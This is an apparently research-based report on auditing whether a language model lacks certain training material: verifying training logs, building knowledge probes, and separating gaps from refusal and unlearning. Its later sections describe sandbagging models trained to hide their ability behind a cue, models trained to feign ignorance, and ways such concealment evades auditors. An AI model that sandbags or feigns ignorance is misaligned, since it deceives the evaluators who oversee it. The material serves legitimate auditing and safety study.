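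Training adjusts the weights according to the average gradient of each batch, and different batches can have the same average. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)² and its gradient is θ − z. A batch containing 2 and 6 has an average gradient of θ − 4, and so does a batch containing 3 and 5. Both change the weight by the same amount, so nobody can tell from the resulting weight whether the model was trained on the 6.

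A dishonest developer could search its training records for each batch that contains a disputed document and replace it with one that doesn't but has nearly the same effect. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and their experiments show that it is possible with standard models and datasets. An exact match is harder to find for a language model, where billions of weights must change in the same way. But a developer may not need one, because anyone checking the records has to allow for small differences in results between computers.

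A model's weights alone cannot prove that a document was excluded from its corpus, but they can provide evidence. If a model reproduces a long private letter, by far the most likely explanation is that the letter was in the corpus. Failure to reproduce the letter is much weaker evidence that it was excluded. An auditor who cares more about the model's knowledge than about particular documents can ask it questions on the subject instead.

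### Checking the training run

The developer can instead let a verifier check how it produced the weights. During training, the developer logs regular checkpoints, the batches used between them and the settings for each update. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the logged updates and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Once the verifier accepts the log, the auditor has a list of the training documents and can search it like any open corpus.

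Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the name Proof-of-Training-Data for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. One of the two checks they propose to help expose a false log requires the developer to commit in advance to a random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, such as the starting weights. If the seed also fixes the order of the data, the developer has much less freedom to substitute convenient batches later.

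The other check relies on a model's tendency to temporarily fit recent examples too closely. Banaei and colleagues found that the average trace of an inserted document faded to 68% of its peak after 1,000–2,000 updates, and to 19% after 12,000–16,000. A verifier can therefore search an early checkpoint for evidence that has mostly disappeared from the finished model. Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught every attack known from earlier research on training logs.

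*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that full verification amounts to training the model again, because the verifier has to repeat every update. OLMo 2 1B's midtraining took 23,852 updates, and Banaei and colleagues saved 24 checkpoints when they repeated it. A verifier who repeated a random six of the 24 stretches of training between checkpoints would need a quarter of the original computation and would still have a 75% chance of missing a single falsified stretch. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the computation needed for each check. But at about 12 bytes per weight, saving one after every update would take nearly 300 TB for a model with only a billion weights. The developer also has to show the verifier its checkpoints and data, which it may regard as trade secrets.

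A log can also miss some kinds of cheating. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* considers a developer that trains first on its own private data, then on the approved data. The verifier must therefore confirm that the log begins with random starting weights. A developer could also add a few documents that change the weights by less than the margin allowed for differences between computers. Thudi and colleagues conclude that even a complete log can't formally prove that particular data was absent. They suggest verifiable computation, in which the developer produces a cryptographic proof that it ran a stated program correctly.

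Even an honest log lists only the text used in training, so the developer also needs to log the source material behind any machine-written text. The developer has to start logging before the first update, because an auditor can't reconstruct the log from the finished model.

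## Probing a model for gaps in its knowledge

An auditor without a training log can still test whether the finished model knows the excluded subject by using a knowledge probe, a set of questions or texts about that subject. Many probes need only a chat window, but a model can answer wrongly for several reasons besides a gap in its training corpus, and auditors spend most of their effort ruling those out.

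### Building the probe

The auditor first defines the subject precisely enough that two people would agree on which questions belong to it. It helps to divide the subject into topics and write questions on each, because a filter may have removed one topic and missed another.

The questions should be closed-book, meaning that the prompt doesn't contain the needed information. The model also shouldn't be able to work out the answers by reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a test of how many obscure facts a model knows, excludes questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, such as arithmetic on years. Each question must also identify its subject. Many paintings are titled "Madonna and Child", so a question about one of them needs a further detail, such as the year. About 12% of the harder questions that Li drew from Wikidata, a public database of facts, lacked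 such a detail at first.

Using a language model to write the questions is risky. When Li prompted GPT-5 for questions at several levels of difficulty, about 82% of them fell into the two easiest of seven levels. A model can also write reliable questions only about facts it has learned, so its questions will miss any gap it shares with the model under test. It is safer to write the questions from textbooks or articles on the subject and check each answer against a second source.

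A question's wording can also hide what a model knows. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the local map. Most of the models that knew the new map still gave the old answer to a plain question, but gave the new one when the question named the reform. An auditor should therefore ask each question with and without such a cue. The plain version shows what an ordinary user would get, and the version with the cue is a better test of whether the model has the knowledge.

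The control questions cover subjects the filter should not have removed. They should match the target questions in format, in difficulty and in how often the answer appears on the web. O'Brien and colleagues used two sets of controls from MMLU for their biology filter. One covered school and college biology, and the other covered the 53 subjects unrelated to biology. The researchers left virology and medical genomics out of both sets because these were too close to the target. A low score on the biology set would suggest that the filter had removed ordinary biology too.

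To match facts by frequency, the auditor needs a count for each one. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) simply counts the sentences in the corpus that mention both halves of the fact, such as a company and its founder. If the corpus is secret, the auditor can use a public web corpus instead.

Finally, the auditor gives the same questions to a comparison model that is known to have been trained on the material. Ideally, the two models differ only in whether the material was excluded, as with the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained alongside their filtered ones. If no such model is available, the auditor can use an open model of similar size whose training corpus can be searched for the answers. If the comparison model also fails, the questions are probably too hard to show whether the model under test was trained on the material.

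### Rare facts and missing facts

Matching for frequency matters because models often fail to learn facts that appear only a few times in their corpus. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) measured this on nanochat, a family of small models trained only on the public FineWeb-Edu corpus. The researchers took 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, retrieved up to 100 documents from the corpus for each, and searched them for the answer. They then had a language model judge whether the text around each match answered the question. They found answers to 66.2% of the questions this way.

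A nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights correctly answered 19.6% of the supported questions, which concern facts in its corpus, and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. At these rates, it would get about 1,920 supported questions and 1,210 unsupported ones wrong, so about 61% of its wrong answers would concern facts that were in its corpus. A right answer is far better evidence that a fact was in the corpus than a wrong answer is that it was missing, since about 98% of right answers concern supported facts.

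The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. The smallest models, with about 560 million weights, got less than 1% of the supported questions right, however common the answer. Recall also rises with frequency in bigger training runs. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the corpus and the chance that an OLMo model recalls it.

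Developers face the same problem when explaining their own models' mistakes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, Yandex, 2026) reports that a small model with web search beat a larger one without it on short factual questions, so the answers were online. The team collected the five most useful pages for each question and looked for them in its training data. Only 35% were in the final corpus. Filters had removed 24%, and the other 41% had never been in the raw data. Adding these pages improved the scores in training experiments.

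Yandex then greatly enlarged its corpus, but factual scores did not rise as expected, and some longer training runs scored lower than shorter ones. The team attributed this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the text. If that is right, a developer can weaken a model's knowledge of a subject by adding text about other things, without removing any text about that subject.

### Four formats

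| Format | What the auditor measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which of several listed options the model picks | Guessing, and clues in the options |
| Cloze | How probable the model finds each answer when it sees only the question | Common phrases can score well regardless of the facts |
| Free response | Whether the model's own answer is correct | Depends on the grader, and the model may decline to answer |
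| Loss on target text | How well the model predicts passages on the subject | Also reflects the style and age of the text |

An auditor can run multiple-choice and free-response tests through a chat window, but the other two need the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. In a cloze test, the auditor usually averages the log-probability over the tokens of each answer, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage, and counts the answer with the highest average as the model's choice.

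Free-response questions leave the least room for lucky guesses, but the score depends on how strict the grading is. On a second set of supported questions, the same nanochat model scored 11.4% when Gu and colleagues required an exact match with a listed answer, and 17.3% when a language model judged the replies. An auditor should record refusals separately from wrong answers. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked the model each refused question again and instructed it to answer.

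### Picking the longest answer

Multiple choice is the most common format and the easiest to misread. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test. Random guessing among its four options should score 25%, but they found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. Question writers probably lengthen the correct answer by adding qualifications to make it strictly true.

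Three language models that were given only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two corrected versions of the test. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, which excludes questions that make sense only alongside their options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer.

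The correction makes a large difference. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full test and 43.2% on the 868 harder questions. The model with the stricter filter scored 39.9% and 34.7%. Always picking the longest answer requires no knowledge of biology, yet on the full test it scored only about seven points below the unfiltered model and beat the model with the stricter filter.

Even 34.7% is above chance, with a 95% interval of about 32% to 38%. Some of the margin above chance may be knowledge that the filter missed, and some may come from clues left in the options, since a question stayed in the test if even one of the three models had guessed wrong. The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze version, which has no options to compare. Reporting only the cloze result would make the filter look more complete than reporting only the multiple-choice result, so an auditor should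 ask for both.

The filter might also have removed exam-style text and left the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their blocklist flagged. Both models gained only about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap. The researchers also wrote 1,000 new questions for an open-book test, in which the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well, which shows that they could understand such questions and lacked only the facts.

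### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An auditor gives a model 400 four-option questions on an excluded subject and 400 matched controls. The model scores 28% on the targets and 62% on the controls. The 95% interval for the target score is

0.28 ± 1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 400) = 0.28 ± 0.044

or about 24% to 32%. Chance is 25%, so the score is consistent with pure guessing. It is also consistent with some knowledge. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 28% then corresponds to knowing 4% of the answers, and the top of the interval to knowing about 10%. The control score corresponds to knowing about 49%. With 1,000 target questions and the same 28%, the interval would be 25.2% to 30.8%, just enough to exclude chance.

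The difference between targets and controls is 34 points, give or take about 7, which is far too large to be luck. Several explanations are still open:

- The corpus lacked the material, because the developer removed it or never collected it.
- The corpus contained the material, but too rarely for a model of this size to learn it, and the frequency matching was poor.
- The model learned the material, but post-training taught it to refuse or to answer wrongly.
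- The target questions are harder than the controls, or some of the listed answers are wrong.
- The model has the knowledge but needs a different wording, format or language to use it.

A comparison model can rule some of these out. Suppose a model of the same size that was trained on the subject scores 58% on the targets and 61% on the controls. The target questions are then only slightly harder, so bad questions can't explain a 34-point difference. Poor frequency matching also becomes less likely, unless the comparison model's corpus covers the subject unusually well. If the comparison model scored 30% on the targets, the auditor would have to start again with better questions.

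### How obscure a fact can be

Li's test helps an auditor judge whether rarity could explain a low score. It has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. A question's level depends on the smallest of six reference models that answers it. Across 93 open-weight models, the average score rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights.

Li uses this relationship in reverse to estimate the size of commercial models from their scores, with a 90% interval that extends about threefold in either direction. The levels are more useful for an audit. If a model reliably answers questions at the fourth level but fails on target facts that similar models learn at the second, rarity is a poor explanation for the failure.

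The method scores both wrong answers and refusals as zero, so cautious models appear to know less than they do. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, against 73.5% for the older Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals. Li also discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a larger reference model failed where a smaller one had succeeded, which usually means the question is ambiguous. But the same pattern would appear if a developer had removed a subject from the larger model's corpus, so an auditor should read those questions before discarding them.

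A model's score also depends on how much it reasons before answering. Across 30 pairs of the same model with and without extended reasoning, extended reasoning raised the score by 2.3 points on average and by 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Any probe that suggests a gap is therefore worth repeating with reasoning switched on.

### Finding the cutoff date

Auditors can locate a model's cutoff date with questions about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) has 1,713 questions based on news reports and looks for the dates at which a model's accuracy changes sharply. The questions must be impossible to answer in advance, but the language model that drafted them sometimes wrote ones that weren't, such as a question asking for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

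Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, applied a similar test to commercial models in August 2026. Each model had to choose which of eight events happened on a given day. Accuracy fell gradually rather than all at once, because models can guess some events that happen soon after their cutoff, and because the training data contains less text about recent events than people will eventually write. Shankar therefore estimates the cutoff as the midpoint of this decline.

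For GPT-5.4, the estimate agreed with the date OpenAI published. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5's cutoff as May 2026, but the model's answers seemed to show no more knowledge than those of earlier models with a January cutoff, and a test on versions of software packages gave the same result. The corpus may contain little text from those last months. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, and Shankar presents all the estimates as speculative. One small OpenAI model made so many errors throughout that its curve had no clear edge, so its knowledge appeared to include future events.

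Auditors can also estimate a model's knowledge cutoff without asking it questions. Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model predicts successive versions of the same documents. The month whose version it predicts best is its effective cutoff, which is often earlier than the published one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reuses this procedure.

Dates alone can't show which events a model knows. *FutureBench* (2026) tests five models on 1,827 questions about events from before their cutoffs, but still asks each model every question without supporting text to find out which ones it can answer. In *TiEBe* (2025), accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022 and fell for those from 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs. Most models also refused more questions about that last period. Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even on older events,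 so an auditor who treated its refusals as ignorance would misjudge what it knows.

### Models that have read only old text

Probes are easiest to evaluate on models known to have been trained without certain text. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, is one of many. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models limited to text from before 1918, lists others, including TiMaGPT (twelve small English models with yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022) and Ranke-4B (cutoffs from 1913 to 1946). Researchers build such models partly to study forecasting without hindsight, so they need to know whether later text has leaked in.

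The first test measures surprise. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated the loss on each in bits per byte:

bits per byte = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss from natural logarithms to bits, and dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. Talkie's average surprise rose for events after its cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

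Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did the same with 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines for their own model, TypewriterLM, and several others. Surprise rose from around the cutoff onwards for the historical models but stayed roughly level for a modern Llama model. This is good evidence that the cutoffs worked overall. But an average over a decade can't reveal a handful of leaked events, so the researchers also asked each model to explain the events and give their years, using the 1,744 questions that a modern Gemini model could answer correctly.

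The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% (one of 1,168) of those after it. A model that recalls so few of the events it has read about will also recall few leaked ones. If it recalls about one in 16, one recalled event suggests that the corpus covers around 16 later events, and probably more, because leaked facts tend to be rare. TimeCapsuleLLM, with a cutoff of 1875, recalled no events from before or after its cutoff, so its result doesn't show whether its corpus contains leaks. As Luo and colleagues point out, a leak test works only on a model that can recall events from before the cutoff.

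Under a strict standard, Talkie recalled 34.5% of earlier events and none of the 1,025 later ones. Under a looser standard that ignores the year, it recalled 0.9% of the later events. Its developers had found that it contained information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany, so a long general list with strict grading can miss a leak that a few targeted questions would reveal.

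Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks found with the probe in TypewriterLM, knowledge of Czechoslovakia's founding in 1918 and of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to books in the training corpus. The library catalogue dates a journal or series by its first year, so later volumes of a series that began before 1913 passed the date filter. Finding this cause required the corpus and its catalogue as well as the probe.

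Talkie also shows the value of a comparison model. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb with the same design and amount of compute. Talkie scored lower than the twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. They suspect that the rest comes from badly transcribed pages and a different mix of subjects. An auditor who kept those questions would have attributed about twice as much of the difference to the cutoff as it explains.

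### Gaps nobody thought to test

All these probes test a subject that somebody chose in advance, so they can miss a filter's unexpected side effects. The simplest remedy is to draw pages at random from an encyclopedia, write questions on each, and look for topics on which the model does much worse than a comparison model. But this is a slow way to find small gaps. If a gap covers 0.1% of the pages, a random sample of 1,000 will include only one of them on average, and a few wrong answers about one page wouldn't stand out.

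Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search more efficiently by following the model's errors:

1. Take 40 random paragraphs from 7.1 million Wikipedia pages and have GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions on each.
2. Put the questions to the model under test, and mark the paragraphs on which it gets more than half wrong.
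3. Find other paragraphs with similar meaning, and test 40 of those.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, dropping starting points that no longer lead to many errors.

Across eight models, the average error rate was 38% on questions found this way, compared with 30% on questions found by an earlier method, AutoBencher. The search deliberately looks for failures, so the 38% is not an estimate of the models' overall ignorance. The search may also miss an isolated gap that doesn't resemble any early error.

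A wrong answer doesn't show that the text was absent from the training data, particularly for Wikipedia, which most developers include. An auditor looking for exclusions should ask several models from different developers the same questions. Topics that all of them get wrong are probably just hard or rare, so the auditor should follow up, using matched controls, on topics that only one model gets wrong.

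A search limited to Wikipedia will miss gaps in subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. *LLMpedia* (2026) instead has a model write its own encyclopedia. Of 1,000 random articles from one that GPT-5-mini wrote, only 567 were on subjects that Wikipedia covers. This method works well for discovering what a model knows but poorly for discovering gaps, because a missing article may mean only that the model wrote about something else. When three models each wrote 120,000 articles, only 7.3% of the combined subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias.

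Users' questions are another source of topics. Yandex sorted users' legal questions and the legal documents in its corpus by area of law. The documents were mostly about criminal and international law, while users more often wanted practical help, for example with administrative law. When the team gave its base model the number of an article in a Russian statute, the model reproduced the article's text correctly only 6% of the time. In response, Yandex collected the legal codes directly.

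## Telling missing knowledge from refusal

Suppose a developer reports that it removed text about poisons from a model's pretraining data. An auditor asks the model how amatoxins damage the liver, and it replies that it has no information on the subject. This reply would be expected if the report is true, but it has three other possible causes.

### Four causes of an empty answer

The model may never have learned the material, because the corpus lacked it or mentioned it too rarely. It may know the material but decline to share it, because post-training rewarded refusals on that subject. The developer may have applied machine unlearning, further training meant to stop a model from producing particular knowledge. Or the model may feign ignorance, by claiming not to know something it could state or by giving wrong answers when it could give right ones.

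Refusal training and unlearning are both forms of suppression, which is post-training that hides or disrupts what a model has learned. Suppression and missing knowledge can occur together, since a model can refuse questions on a subject it knows nothing about.

The difference matters because knowledge a model suppresses is easier to recover than knowledge it never learned. According to O'Brien and colleagues, people with access to a model's weights can consistently undo existing suppression safeguards with a few hundred updates of further training, or fewer. Their models trained on filtered data resisted such training for up to 10,000 updates.

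Ignorance of a subject also isn't evidence of a model's values, because failing to answer for lack of knowledge doesn't show whether the model would withhold the information if it had it. It may help readily once it has a search tool, just as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on open-book questions.

### What the wording of a reply is worth

A model can say it doesn't know something because it was trained to say so. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reproduces a list of stock replies for models to give about forgotten subjects, including "That hasn't been included in my training data." A model trained on such replies could say this about a subject its corpus covered thoroughly.

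Refusals can also look like answers. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) describes models that change the subject, leave out information or repeat a government's position instead of openly refusing. Software that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" misses these refusals, so the researchers had another language model judge each reply.

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) reports an 86-turn conversation in Korean in which an unnamed commercial model analysed other companies but would not analyse its own provider, citing, for example, a lack of access to internal documents. The model thus claimed to be unable to do a task it did for other companies, which Lee calls "learned incapacity", after learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up after repeated uncontrollable events. Lee suggests that post-training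 gives low rewards to answers in sensitive areas until the model tends to withhold them.

One conversation with one model can't test that suggestion, and Lee makes no claim about the cause or about how common the pattern is. Lee also chose the material because it contained such refusals, and pressed the model on its contradictions. Still, it is useful to give a model the same task on a sensitive subject and an ordinary one. If it completes only the ordinary task, it has the skill but may lack the facts for the sensitive one.

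### The tests and what each cause predicts

The auditor therefore has to look beyond the reply. The base model in the table is the model as it stood before post-training.

| Test | Never learned | Declines | Unlearned | Feigns ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related and indirect questions | Fails however the auditor asks | Often answers harmless questions that need the same facts | Mostly fails, but some rewordings succeed | Answers inconsistently |
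| Recognition against recall | Near chance at recognition too | Recognises answers well, if it responds at all | Often near chance at both | Near chance, or below it |
| Base model | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Usually succeeds |
| Internal signals | No sign of the right answer | A refusal signal, often with a safety component | Traces of unlearning | Possible signs of deception |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | Little change on the subject | Refusals may weaken | Knowledge may return | Hard to predict |
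| Speed of relearning | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast, sometimes after one example |

These are tendencies, and several depend on how the developer trained the model. Each test also needs control questions and, if possible, a comparison model known to lack the material.

### Recognition against recall

A model can fail to produce a fact that it has learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text before it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. For example, a model might correctly name the club where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club.

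The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without extended reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know. Reversed questions were harder to answer freely but no harder as multiple choice. An auditor who relies on free responses could therefore report many gaps that don't exist. The encoding rates would probably be lower for obscure subjects, since most developers train their models on Wikipedia.

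Multiple-choice questions can also expose deliberate wrong answers. A model that guesses on 400 four-option questions should score between about 21% and 29%. A model that scores 15% is probably recognising correct answers and avoiding them, unless the options are misleading or the answer key is wrong.

### A shared refusal signal

When a model refuses, its internal state may indicate why. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on grounds of safety, privacy or policy in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote prompts in matched sets of four, using templates such as one that asks how to find somebody's phone number. In each set, the knowledge prompt names something fictional or otherwise unsupported, and the safety prompt names something real but sensitive. Each of these two has a control, a nearly identical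 prompt that the model should answer.

A set was included in the final 213 only if all six test models refused both kinds of prompt and answered both controls. The six were three models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2), each in its original form and after extra training in both kinds of refusal.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues averaged the difference between the numbers for refused prompts and those for their controls. This gave two directions, one for knowledge and one for safety. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, a substantial overlap.

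The signals for the two kinds of refusal overlapped unevenly. A classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was also 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Signals specific to each kind became distinct mainly in the last few layers, where the knowledge signal favoured words about availability and the safety signal favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then selects the reason.

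This is of limited help to an auditor. Many of the knowledge prompts concern things that don't exist, which no corpus could have covered, whereas an audit is about real facts. The researchers also didn't test a model trained to claim ignorance of a subject it knows, and such a model might produce the knowledge signal too. So the signal can suggest what kind of refusal a model is giving, but it can't establish that the knowledge is missing. The study covers only single-turn prompts, and the method needs the model's weights.

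### Do models refuse what they don't know?

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that one model's refusals were a very poor guide to what it didn't know. Qwen3-1.7B answered 30% of 784 questions correctly, refused 19% and got 51% wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its cutoff date, and nearly all of those questions name a year. The model refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, though it got two-thirds of them wrong. For example, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong man. The date in the question seems to have triggered the refusals. An auditor who relied on this model's refusals would have found its ignorance of events after the cutoff but missed its ignorance of earlier facts.

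Kazei also tested whether the model's internal state, just before its first word, predicts whether it will refuse or give a wrong answer. A classifier can do well at this by using cues in the question, such as the year, so Kazei compared it with classifiers that used only features of the question. Using the internal state improved accuracy by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was 2.2 points, which could be noise, although the gain was much larger on two other question sets. An auditor should ask for the same comparison before trusting a claim that a model's internal state reveals what knowledge it has.

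When Kazei shifted Qwen's internal state away from refusal, most of the refusals became wrong answers, so Qwen had mostly refused questions it could not answer. The main caveats are that the models were small, that Qwen graded its own answers, and that 330 of the questions came from files written to provoke refusals. A second grader with web search substantially agreed with Qwen's grades but was stricter.

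Pan and colleagues propose the Refusal Index, a general measure of how closely a model's refusals track its ignorance. It is the rank correlation, across questions, between the chance that the model refuses and the chance that it would answer wrongly. A score of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means the two are unrelated. They estimate the index from the model's first replies and a second pass in which the model must answer the questions it refused.

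Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 questions and gets 280 of the other 700 wrong. On the second pass, it answers the 300 it refused and gets 240 wrong. These invented figures give an error rate of 80% on refused questions and 40% on the rest, for an index of about 0.57. The model answered 60 of the refused questions correctly, so an auditor who counted every refusal as a gap would have been wrong about up to a fifth of them.

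Across 16 models and five datasets, the index depended more on a model's family than on its size or accuracy. Claude models scored highest. Prompts that asked for more or less caution changed refusal rates a lot but the index much less. For five open models, the index averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia. It fell to 0.24 when the prompt included contradictory information and to 0.32 when the prompt included a text without the answer.

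The index assumes that a model answers as well as it can on the second pass. If a model responded as if it lacked knowledge it has, that assumption would fail and its refusals would look well founded.

### Unlearned models after unrelated training

Suppressed knowledge sometimes returns after further training on harmless data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 200 invented authors, whom a model could not have learned about elsewhere. The researchers took a version of Llama 2 that knew all 200, made it unlearn ten, and then trained it further on one of two sets. The first contained other facts about the ten unlearned authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the questions it had unlearned.

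The second set restored more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods. In one comparison, the first set restored none, even after many updates. Similar sentence structure therefore mattered more than a shared subject. A model that never read about the ten authors should not be able to name them after either kind of training, so a model that can must have kept the knowledge.

A small study, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, used school mathematics to train six versions of Llama 3 8B, each of which had unlearned hazardous biology by a different method. One version's biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its general knowledge score fell slightly. Another's biology score rose by only five points, so a small rise doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. In a third, both scores rose, with general knowledge going from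 25% to 55%, which suggests that the training had repaired a badly damaged model. Without the general knowledge score, an auditor could mistake such a repair for the return of biology knowledge.

Higher scores can also overstate what a model has regained. When the study tried a second way of restoring knowledge, by changing the model's internal signals, only 40–47% of a sample of newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. The study also checked whether unlearning works by triggering refusals. In the one version that allowed a clean test, removing the refusal signal cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but left the biology score unchanged, so refusal and unlearning were separate, at least in that model.

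Unlearning also leaves traces. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a model had undergone unlearning, even from its responses to unrelated prompts. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that an outsider may be able to infer which subjects a developer targeted even when they can't retrieve any knowledge of those subjects. However, Chen, Pal and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled examples, and an outside auditor may have none for the unlearning method the developer used.

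### Feigned ignorance

Deliberate underperformance in tests, or sandbagging, is the hardest cause to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which a team of auditors examined five models. Other researchers had trained two of them to do worse unless the prompt contained a hidden cue. The auditors read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined internal signals, but classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three models that were not sandbagging, which had odd habits or unusual scores. The only model they declared fit to deploy was Cedar, a sandbagger trained to imitate a weaker model.

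In a second phase the auditors could also train the models. A single correct worked example raised Cedar's scores sharply and revealed that it was sandbagging, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Later analysis found that training on one example of the test restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a quick improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The tests covered reasoning, coding and science questions. The sandbagging models were directly trained to sandbag, and models that do so without such training may behave differently.

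Many models are bad at pretending not to know things. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models playing characters who could not have heard or understood something. The 11 open-weight models used information the character lacked in most of their replies, although most of these models could correctly identify what the character perceived. Most of the six proprietary models kept to the character's knowledge. Indirect questions may therefore reveal what a weaker model is hiding, but are less likely to work on a strong one. Better methods can improve auditors' chances, as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found with three families of models trained to keep secrets.

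### Working a case through the table

Suppose the developer in the opening example has released the weights of both its base model and its finished assistant. (The figures here are invented.) The auditor writes 400 four-option questions on mushroom poisons and 400 matched controls on ordinary medicine. The assistant scores 27% on the poisons, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 60% on the controls. It also fails indirect questions, such as why a patient who seems to be recovering from mushroom poisoning might get worse on the third day.

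The base model scores 58% on the poison questions when the prompt includes a few example questions to show the format. It must therefore have learned the subject, although the earlier results fit a gap in the corpus. Either the developer's filter failed or the material returned in midtraining. An ordinary refusal is also unlikely, because the assistant chose an option for nearly every question, so the remaining explanations are unlearning and feigned ignorance.

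The auditor then trains a copy of the assistant on arithmetic. The copy's score on the poisons rises to 49%, while its score on the controls stays at 60%. This points to unlearning, though feigned ignorance could produce the same result. The distinction hardly matters for the developer's claim, because either way the knowledge is still in the weights and filtering did not keep it out.

If the base model had scored 26% and a similar model trained on the subject had scored 57%, missing knowledge would be the best explanation. The auditor would still need to ask whether the developer had altered the base model before releasing it, and then measure how quickly the model relearns the subject.

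### With chat access alone

An auditor who has only a chat window can't use the last four tests in the table. They can most reliably show that a model does have the knowledge. A few correct closed-book answers to hard questions are enough, once the auditor has checked that the model isn't searching the web.

Each question is worth asking many times. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Qwen3 models trained to give false answers on Chinese politics occasionally gave true ones. If a model answers correctly 10% of the time, the chance of getting no correct answer is 35% in ten attempts and 4% in 30.

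An auditor can also adapt Son and colleagues' matched prompts for chat by asking about the real poison, an invented one and a harmless compound in the same words. If the model replies that the invented poison is unfamiliar but declines to discuss the real one, it at least recognises the real name. If it gives the same reply to both, the auditor learns little.

If every attempt fails, the auditor can report that the tests found no sign of the knowledge, but not that the model never learned it.

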